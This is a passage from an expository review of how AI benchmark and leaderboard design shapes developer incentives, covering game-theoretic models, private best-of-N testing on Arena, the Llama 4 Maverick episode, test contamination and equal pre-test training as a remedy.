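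Under these assumptions, the models rank in order of quality in any equilibrium. If a weaker model ranked first, its developer would have to consider first place worth the effort of the training. The stronger model's developer could retake first place with no more effort, so it would, and the original choices would not be an equilibrium.

However, an equilibrium may not exist. In an invented case, first place is worth 10 units of effort to each developer and second place is worth 4. The weaker developer can overtake the stronger with 2 units of training for the test, and does so because it gains 6. The stronger developer responds with its own training, and each keeps adding more until the weaker developer would need more than 6 units to get ahead and gives up. The stronger developer then has no reason to keep training for the test, and once it stops, the weaker one can overtake it with 2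 units again. If overtaking had taken 7 units from the start, neither developer would have trained for the test.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the only possible equilibrium is one in which no developer does extra training for the test. That equilibrium doesn't exist if any developer can overtake the model directly above its own for less than the higher rank is worth. Developers are most likely to be able to do this when models' scores are close together, as they are on saturated tests and on new ones that are very hard for every model. It is also more likely when rewards rise sharply at one rank, as press coverage may at first place.

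They say in their abstract that current benchmarks lead to games without an equilibrium, but this depends on how much effort it takes to overtake a competitor. To estimate that effort, they trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality. At the start, a developer could have changed the ranking with only 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples.

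One proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same training for the test before scoring it. This brings all the models closer to their limits, where further training achieves little. After 3,000 training steps for each model, a developer would need at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

The exact figure is not very reliable because it is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of about 3,000 steps. The general pattern is more convincing because the scores visibly level off. A little tuning may also be enough. In one worked example, a developer values moving up a rank as much as what it spends on 1,000 units of training, and about four units of tuning for everyone remove the temptation. However, the formula behind this result leaves out a constant factor.

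Tune-before-test works only if the organiser can train every model, which is difficult when a company offers its model only through its own servers. Tuning also changes the test to measure how well a model can learn the task, while a customer who uses the model as it comes wants to know how good it is without special training. The theory leaves out random error in scores and assumes developers know the quality of one another's models. *Leaderboard Incentives* also does not cover training on the test questions, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as a way of rigging a vote among tasks.

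### Win rates and variety

With voting sites, it also matters that people can use different models for different jobs. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) examines the kinds of models that developers would build if they wanted people to choose theirs as often as possible.

In Donahue and Raghavan's theory, each model has a value on each task, and users usually pick the model with the highest value. The probability that they pick a model is proportional to e^(value/β), where a larger β means more mistakes. A model's win rate is the average probability that users pick it. Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the probability of being picked by the value the model provides.

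Suppose there are two tasks, an existing model has a value of 5 on each, and β = 1. A new developer can divide 12 points of value between the tasks. The last column shows the average value users get when they choose between the two models.

| New model's values | Win rate | Weighted win rate | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

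A developer who wants the highest win rate builds the all-rounder, which is slightly better than the existing model at both tasks. Users would gain much more from the specialist, because they could use it for one task and the existing model for the other. The plain win rate doesn't reward this larger gain, since a model can't win more than 100% of the time. With a value of 8 on its task, the specialist would already win 95% of the comparisons there, so its last four points hardly affect its win rate.

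The result depends on the new model's strength. With only 8 points to divide, an even split wins 27% of the time and a specialist wins 48%, so the specialist scores higher even on plain win rate. Donahue and Raghavan prove that under the plain rule, once a new model is strong enough, the developer will always spread its strengths to equalise its win rates across tasks. Under the weighted rule, the developer puts everything into one task, and users are better off in the cases where the plain rule would have produced an all-rounder.

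The same thing happens when two developers make small improvements to existing models. Because one developer's win is the other's loss, both gain most from improving on the same task, the one where their models are most evenly matched. Under the weighted rule, they gain most from improving on different tasks if their models are already different enough.

A scoring rule can also steer developers toward the wrong improvements. If a model with a value of 5 competes with one whose value is 1, users get 4.93 on average. If the weaker model improves to 4, users get only 4.73, because they choose it by mistake more often. In one of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, a model is behind on both tasks and any improvement to it makes users worse off. The weighted rule does slightly worse than the plain one in that example. Donahue and Raghavan prove that with two developers and small improvements, the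 weighted rule does worse only in cases of this kind.

Donahue and Raghavan also tried the rules on real scores from MT-Bench-101, which rates models from 0 to 10 on 13 tasks. They gave a hypothetical new model 120 points to divide among the tasks and had it compete with the three weakest models. Under the plain win rate, it scored the maximum of 10 on seven tasks and 6.06 to 9.88 on the other six, enough to win each of those six about 96% of the time. Under the weighted rule, it scored 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the thirteenth. Users gained more overall from the model under the weighted rule, but those who needed the thirteenth task got nothing from it.

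The weighted rule depends on how much each answer was worth to the voter, so a site that uses it has to collect the kind of marks that Arena avoids. A developer could also try to attract voters who give everything a ten. Specialist models are less useful to people who want to use only one model. Haghtalab and colleagues' pluralistic ranking also rewards a model that suits some people very well, but it doesn't require marks.

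### A contest between developers with different strengths

Donahue and Raghavan's newcomer can build any mixture of strengths for the same total. Real developers may find some abilities much easier to improve than others. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, include these differences in a contest among N developers. Developer i aims to maximise

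u_i = [1/(N − 1)] Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(x_i)

The sums cover every rival j and every category k, such as maths or coding. θ is a developer's ability in a category, σ turns a lead in ability into a probability of winning, and w_k is the category's weight. The cost c depends on the total investment x_i. Each developer's production function determines how much ability it gets from each kind of investment.

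A stable outcome exists if returns on investment diminish fast enough relative to how sharply σ responds to a small lead. Otherwise, developers can keep overtaking one another endlessly, as in Chen and colleagues' game.

If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If they differ enough, they may specialise. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as its rival in one category, and each invests only in the category where it is stronger. In another example, the developers choose different kinds of investment but still end up with nearly the same balance of abilities.

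Raman and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Arena's records of 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They used the eight categories available throughout that period. To find each developer's relative strengths, they took its best model's score in each category at each date, then subtracted the model's overall strength and the category's average.

Apart from some clusters, developers' relative strengths were no more alike than random shuffling would produce. Google and Meta did relatively well in creative writing and long conversations and less well in coding and maths. OpenAI and Anthropic did relatively well at following instructions. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Some of this persistence is automatic, because a developer's best model in one quarter may still be its best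 in the next.

This method can't detect a shift in effort that all developers make at the same rate, such as from creative writing to coding. Subtracting the category averages would remove the change, and Arena's scores wouldn't show it even before that step because they are relative within each category.

### Do developers catch up where they are behind?

To study how developers respond to gaps, Raman and colleagues examined 106 times that one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For each category, they compared the old model's gap to the best rival with the new model's improvement, controlling for the developer's usual improvement in that category and the quarter of the release. A gap that was 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and in every robustness check, although the estimate varied from 3.3 to 9.5 points.

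Luck in the votes could produce part of this pattern. A model with an unluckily low score looks further behind than it is, so its successor seems to improve more than it did. Raman and colleagues tested for this by splitting 116,257 Arena battles into random halves and calculating a score for each model in each half. Since the model is the same in both halves, any apparent catching up must be noise. They found only about 1 point of catching up per 10, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

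It is less clear that competition explains this. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its rivals' strength, a stronger rival didn't predict a stronger new model, though it probably would have if developers were mainly chasing the leader. A simpler possible explanation is that a developer releases a model that is unusually weak at maths, notices, and returns to its normal standard with the next one, which it might do even without a public leaderboard.

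The field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. This may be partly because Arena listed more models, which tends to fill the space near the top. However, the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't only due to a few companies releasing more versions. Voters may also find it harder to tell good models apart now, which would shrink the gaps even if the models' real abilities had not converged.

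Raman and colleagues compared these scores with traffic on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader processed 70% of the tokens. That range is wide, since a model 150 points behind would still beat the leader 30% of the time, and many models fell within it by 2026. The 70% share shows that people mostly use good models, but it is little evidence of how much a particular rank is worth.

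Use also became less concentrated. Raman and colleagues measured this with the effective number of developers, 1/Σs², where s is each developer's share of the tokens. Four developers with equal shares give 4, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give about 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold. These figures come from OpenRouter, which carries only part of the world's AI traffic and chooses the model itself for some requests.

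Raman and colleagues say that their data don't establish that evaluation caused any of these changes. Models could become more alike without a leaderboard as methods spread between companies, new developers enter, and computing gets cheaper.

### Where the theories agree and what they assume

All these theories predict that a scoring rule can draw developers' effort away from what users need, even when no one cheats. In all of them, developers respond more to how much a little extra effort would change their reward than to average scores or total prize money.

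Models differ on whether precise measurement is good. In Haupt and colleagues' main model, noise only does harm, and a more precise item should get more weight. But when they add a second developer and a prize for the higher score, a stable outcome exists only if there is enough noise relative to the size of the prize. Raman and colleagues get a similar result when a tiny lead almost guarantees a win. A more precise test therefore gives buyers better information, but it may also intensify competition between closely matched developers if most of the reward goes to first place.

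Whether a test should encourage extra training also depends on whether that training has any value outside the test. Chen and colleagues assume that it has none, so their ideal is for developers to do no extra training at all. Haupt and colleagues assume that better item scores are worth something to society, so their ideal test encourages effort. If a developer trains its model on thousands of coding exercises because coding is on a leaderboard, the training is waste under Chen and colleagues' assumption, but progress under Haupt and colleagues' if people value better coding. Much real training is probably partly waste and partly progress.

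The prediction that win rates make models alike depends on whether developers can choose any mixture of strengths. Donahue and Raghavan assume that a newcomer has this freedom, while Raman and colleagues show that lasting differences in what developers do well can outweigh the pressure to become alike. The 29 persistent strengths and weaknesses on Arena suggest that such differences exist. However, most of the 104 combinations did not persist, and specialisation has declined since its peak.

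None of the theories uses a measured value for what a developer gains from a higher score. Chen and colleagues' race requires a reward larger than the cost of overtaking, and calculating Haupt and colleagues' weights requires a figure for how much developers dislike risk. The theories also mostly treat the organiser as independent, although *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that developers have more reason to influence a test's weights when more depends on the score.

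## Private trials and publishing only the best result

A developer can also climb a leaderboard by entering several versions of its model under anonymous labels and publishing only the highest score, without improving the model or training for the test. This best-of-N selection works even if the versions are equally good, because every measured score includes some luck and the highest usually belongs to a lucky version.

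### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On Arena, about 1,200 votes per version would give an error of that size. Any one version has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%.

On average, the best score is too high by

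σN ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where σ is the standard deviation of the error, φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one version's error falls below x standard deviations. The power N − 1 appears because all the other versions have to score lower than the winner. For N = 27 the result is 2.0σ, so the published score is about 20 points too high.

| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score, if σ = 10 |
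|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few trials. Twenty extra points would raise a model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to only 53%, but could greatly improve its rank. In the French barometer of November 2026, 13 points separated first place on Arena from third.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize the most. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that it comes from random error in the scores, so it affects any leaderboard from which people pick the top entry, including one with private questions. The paper proposes a report that lowers scores to allow for selection, shows how often each model would occupy each rank, and groups models into tiers. If a developer chose a model from 27 private trials, the score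 correction would also have to account for the 26 unpublished results.

### An audit of Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, is the main investigation of private trials on Arena. It uses records of 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in surprisingly few battles.

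Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to find them from the outside. From January to March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena filters out such conversations, so this shouldn't have affected the ranking. Singh and colleagues used answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta" to count 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They found another 16 Meta variants on the image leaderboard. No private variants were found from universities.

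A model's responses don't always identify it correctly. Responses from some of Arena's own experimental models identified them as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign those models by hand. They couldn't identify 14 others. More importantly, they never saw the private variants' scores. The audit shows that Meta had at least 27 chances to get a good result, but not how similar the variants were or how Meta chose between them.

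To see what a developer could gain, the team entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

The paper also simulates larger numbers of variants, but it gives two conflicting figures for the gain. A summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 for 20 variants that differ somewhat in quality. Testing fewer variants can't bring a larger gain under the same assumptions, so the 100 is probably left over from an earlier draft. The figure of about 50 is the better estimate, though it depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed.

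### Who gets the battles and the data

Private trials also give developers data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send to the model, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere could ask Arena for only 20% of its models' data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

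How often Arena showed a model also affected this. One OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in as many as 34% of the battles that the team collected in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka. These figures are a kind of best-of-N result, since they are the highest daily rates from samples of only 100 to 200 battles, and OpenAI and Google had more models and so more chances of a high rate. OpenAI's peak also came just after the release of GPT-4.5, when Arena was deliberately showing the new model more often, but neither point comes close to explaining the tenfold difference.

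Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had hardly appeared in March and April 2025. They call this silent deprecation. It affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, a smaller gap than the total might suggest.

Retiring a model can distort the rankings of those that remain if visitors' questions change over time. In a simulation, the team gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task and shifted the battles from one kind to the other. They then repeated the simulation but retired one model, D, halfway through. D was poor at the early tasks and good at the later ones, so its score stayed low when it would otherwise have risen. The order of the other models also changed, because their early wins and losses against D still counted.

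Visitors' prompts also repeat, so one month's prompts partly preview the next month's test. In an average month, about 20% of the single-turn prompts that reached Cohere were duplicates or close copies, and 7.3% of December 2024's prompts were repeated word for word in January.

To estimate how much this data could help, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

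| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the academic multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training had fitted the model to Arena without improving it in general. But a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether answers to open questions have become more useful, so some of the gain may be real. The experiment also shows only what a developer could do with the data, since the team had no evidence of what other companies trained on.

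### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a developer choosing which version to show became public in April 2025, the same month as the paper. When Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public model soon noticed that it didn't give the lively, emoji-filled answers that the Arena version did.

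Arena, then called LMArena, responded within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers in these battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. After voters scored the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

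In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, a Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is less critical than its title suggests, noting that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* that Meta had "fudged" the results "a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Meta had entered different models in different tests to get higher scores. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

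What LeCun described differs from picking the luckiest of 27 equally good versions. With 3,000 votes for each, luck would have added only about 13 points, and further votes would have gradually removed that gain. A version tuned to please voters keeps its advantage however many people vote, and its score is misleading because customers get a different model. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so it isn't known whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick from among them for its score.

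### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomes some of the paper's recommendations but disputes most of its main claims.

LMArena objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. It explained in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that Singh and colleagues had made the original plot from random numbers with a spread they chose, without using the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation, σ√(2 ln N), that is too high for numbers this small. The exact formula gives 14, so the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are only a few points apart.

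Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more about versions that really differ. Suppose the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the highest measured score will be about 47 points above the average version. Only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 43 are real, meaning that voters do prefer the chosen version. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as selection bias and warn that this bias never disappears, however many votes come in. LMArena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

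LMArena is right that a real difference in voters' preferences isn't a measurement error. But the comparison between developers can still be unfair, because a developer that can try 50 versions on Arena's voters will usually beat an equally capable developer that can try only one. The version voters like most may also not be the most useful, for example if they prefer it for its emojis. The Decoder quotes the organisers as saying that if such testing helps developers suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", but that depends on how well those preferences reflect quality.

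LMArena also argued that the inflation from luck shrinks quickly as new votes arrive. How quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a developer picks the best of 27 equally good versions after 2,000 votes each, the winner's score starts about 15.5 points too high. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the score is still about 8 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and it takes about 13,500 new votes to reduce the excess to 2 points. If Arena discards the old votes, the expected excess is zero from the start.

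LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical Aya models overlap, so their scores don't show a difference in performance. The intervals were about ±21 points, which gives the gap between the scores a standard error of about 15, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But this doesn't refute the paper's argument that a developer allowed to hide one of two results from identical models will hide the lower one. The gap does overstate the benefit of doing so, since the higher of two such scores is on average only 6 points above the model's true score.

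In response to concerns about preferential treatment, LMArena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. However, some of Cohere's entries were part of the study by Singh and colleagues, which reports that Cohere had never tested privately before the study.

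LMArena also denied that its policy was unstated, citing rules on unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. A developer reading the older rules could easily have missed that option. LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which seems inconsistent with the Maverick case.

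LMArena said the researchers had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by its own statistics. Much of this dispute is about the definition of "open". In the paper's current version, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight ones 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. LMArena also said that models appear in unequal numbers of battles because it shows the best ones more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice also gives the leading companies more data.

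Training on Arena data raised a model's ArenaHard score from 23.5% to 49.9%, but this doesn't directly measure performance on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in the usual ways, and it might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena's data. The experiment makes a gain on the real leaderboard likely but doesn't show how large it would be.

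### The five demands and the rules of April 2026

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with the rules that Arena published on 30 April 2026.

| Demand | Rules of April 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may also withdraw a variant during testing | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to Arena's "system's constraints" | No |
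| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version or cheaper and better rivals exist | No |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but new or leading ones may get more battles | Partly |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The two demands that deal directly with best-of-N selection, a limit of three private trials and publication of every score, remain unmet. In the example with an error of 10 points, the limit would have cut the points gained by luck from 20 to 8.5. Publishing every score would let readers allow for luck themselves, but it could also discourage developers from testing early, rough versions, since rivals and journalists would see the failures.

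Arena has instead tried to make the published score independent of the private ones by treating a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Under an earlier version of the policy, LMArena did this only if more than 10 models had been in private testing at the same time. The policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough, or whether the private votes still count afterwards. News outlets can also report a preliminary first place before the fresh votes come in.

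Other rules address what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a score for a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and must release the model within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public one. Only these pre-release scores require written confirmation, but all developers must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days, which gives outsiders time to compare it with its score.

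Arena seems to have become less open with its data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The April 2026 rules mention only "a fraction of the data".

### Entering near-copies in public

Even if Arena banned private trials, a developer could enter several nearly identical models openly and advertise whichever ranked highest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that every entry is public. Developers care about coming first, either overall or in a group such as open-weight or low-cost models.

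A copy gives the developer another chance at a high score, because voters judge it in separate battles and it may, by luck, score higher than the original. It also adds a competitor, whose battles slightly change everyone's fitted scores, including the original's. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, the benefit of the extra chance outweighs any harm from the added competitor. This holds if the model has a real chance of coming first in a group that matters to its developer and the developer isn't already certain to win there.

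In the simplest case, n developers each have one equally good model, so each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one of them enters k copies, its chance becomes k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, entering five copies raises its chance from 10% to 36%.

The researchers then simulated the effect on Arena's leaderboards as of 1 January 2026, treating the published scores as the models' true strengths. With one extra copy, some models rose by seven places or more. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had been compared fewer than 30 times on average, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models in the crowded middle gained most, while the very best gained almost nothing because they had few places left to climb.

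Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer must rank its own models. Arena would fit the scores as usual, then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1500 and copy 2 scores 1512, copy 2's score drops to 1500. If copy 1 scores 1512 and copy 2 scores 1500, both scores stay the same. In both cases the developer's best score is the one copy 1 received, so the second copy adds no chance of a lucky result. Arena wouldn't need to work out which models are copies, which would be hard when companies keep their models secret.

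In the simulations, this removed nearly all the benefit of copying, although a few models still gained up to about two places. If developers ranked their models correctly, the final ranking was also more accurate than Arena's current method, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. It was usually still more accurate when developers made some mistakes, but it was less accurate when their rankings were very poor.

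Developers may also have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one could lead its group. If the company ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model will pull the open one down, so the company does better by ranking the open one first. Applying the correction separately within each group removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in opposite orders on different lists. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking whenever the votes clearly separate two models, so a wrong ranking does less harm as votes accumulate.

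The method doesn't rule out private testing. Hays and colleagues suggest that developers could use private tests to find out how their own models compare, as long as only fresh votes count towards the public score. The constant arrival of new models on Arena is a harder problem. A developer could enter one copy, look at its score, enter another that it ranks above the first, and continue until one scored high by luck. The proofs assume that everyone enters at once, and Hays and colleagues leave models arriving one after another to future work.

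## Training on the test and on tasks like it

Entering several copies of a model gives a developer more chances at a lucky score, while training the model for the test raises every copy's expected score. Adding more votes or questions won't remove the gain from training. How much that gain benefits users depends on what the model learned.

### Four ways to train towards a test

Suppose an arithmetic test includes this question: "A café sells 14 muffins in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many does it sell that day?" A developer has four ways to make its model more likely to answer 42.

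| Training | Example | Effect of replacing the question |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The question itself, with its answer | The advantage disappears |
| Paraphrasing | A baker sells 14 rolls before noon and double that afterwards | The advantage mostly disappears |
| Training on the same kind of task | Thousands of other short word problems, with the answer where the marking program looks for it | The advantage remains |
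| Improving the general skill | Broad training that helps the model reason about quantities anywhere | The advantage remains |

Replacing a test's questions with new ones counters training on the old questions and, unless a new question just rewords an old one, on paraphrases of them. It does not stop developers from training on the same kind of task, and published old questions give them practice material. Training on Arena conversations more than doubled a small model's win rate on ArenaHard.

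It can be hard to tell whether practice on a kind of task has improved a model's general skill. Thousands of word problems may teach the model arithmetic or only teach it to put a number on the last line. If they teach only the format, the higher score is gaming, even if the developer meant no harm.

Developers can also tailor training to a test without writing exercises. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing web documents that resemble benchmark questions. The researchers measure the resemblance for a sample of 10 million documents, train a classifier to predict it for the rest, and rank the whole collection. Even the highest-ranked documents resembled the questions only moderately, so the method finds mostly related text and few copies of the questions.

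### How test questions get into training data

Test questions often get into training data by accident. For *Gaperon*, a paper on their French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish that data. They found about 1% of MMLU's questions word for word in the data for the first version, and 24% in the data for the second. One source was an educational website that had posted many of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations.

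These percentages are rough because an exact search misses questions that are formatted differently and wrongly counts generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

The filters that developers use to select good text may explain part of the increase. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their solutions, among about 100,000 web documents and ranked all the documents with four filters. The filter that OLMo-2's developers used ranked every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, each of those questions would make up about 20 times as large a share of the data as before.

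How much the leaked questions raised scores is less clear. All ten models that Godey and colleagues tested did better on the MMLU questions found in OLMo-2's data than on the rest, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. OLMo-2's gap was 6.2 points, near the middle of that range. Either the other models had also been trained on the leaked questions, or those questions were easier.

Godey and colleagues then deliberately contaminated their 8-billion-parameter model by continuing its training on a mixture that included benchmark test questions. These had to make up 16% of the mixture before the model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a competing open model. Even at 75%, its score was not far above those of its competitors. An AI judge also rated the contaminated versions' writing somewhat lower for coherence, style and originality.

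Contamination also raised some scores on tests that were not in the training mixture. Accuracy on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4% to about 55%, while results on two other tests barely changed. Fresh questions are therefore a less reliable check than they seem. A model trained on leaked exam questions may also do better on a new exam, either because it has learned some of the subject or because it has become better at taking exams.

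### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much "training on the test task" affects comparisons between models. They define the term as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they are concerned that one model may beat another mainly because its developer did more of it.

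They tested 56 models that had been through only the first stage of training, and compared those from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c marks the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α measures how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

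Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all the models the same extra training. They trained each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, which left a small difference between the two groups that was not statistically significant. Models originally trained with more computation still scored higher, so the extra training had not simply made all the models alike.

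To test the explanation, the researchers gave the extra training to copies of the older models. The copies then beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had.

They also changed the format of some tests while keeping the questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. When they scored MMLU by the continuation method, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come from being better at multiple choice.

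Training every model equally on tasks like the test also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. By the researchers' measure, the improvement since November 2023 among models using the same amount of computation shrank to a sixth of its original size.

Practice also lowered the amount of training computation at which abilities seemed to emerge. Without practice, models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until their training used about 10²² calculations. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models may therefore show up in models trained with a sixteenth of the computation, once they have learned the format.

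The GSM8K and MMLU results call for different interpretations. Learning to choose among listed options doesn't add to a model's knowledge, but training on 600,000 maths problems can teach it mathematics. Someone who asks a newer model to solve a word problem benefits from that training, even if an older model could have caught up if given the same problems. The experiment is good evidence that the newer models were no better than the older ones at learning mathematics, but weaker evidence that their higher scores didn't reflect better mathematical ability.

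### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose equal training as a general remedy, the same idea as Chen and colleagues' tune-before-test. They draw an analogy with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried the remedy of equal preparation on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. In direct tests, even benchmarks of similar skills often ranked the models differently. After equal preparation, the rankings largely agreed, and one number per model was enough to predict most of its scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend making equal preparation a standard part of testing, but they accept that direct testing remains useful for judging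 whether a model is ready for use.

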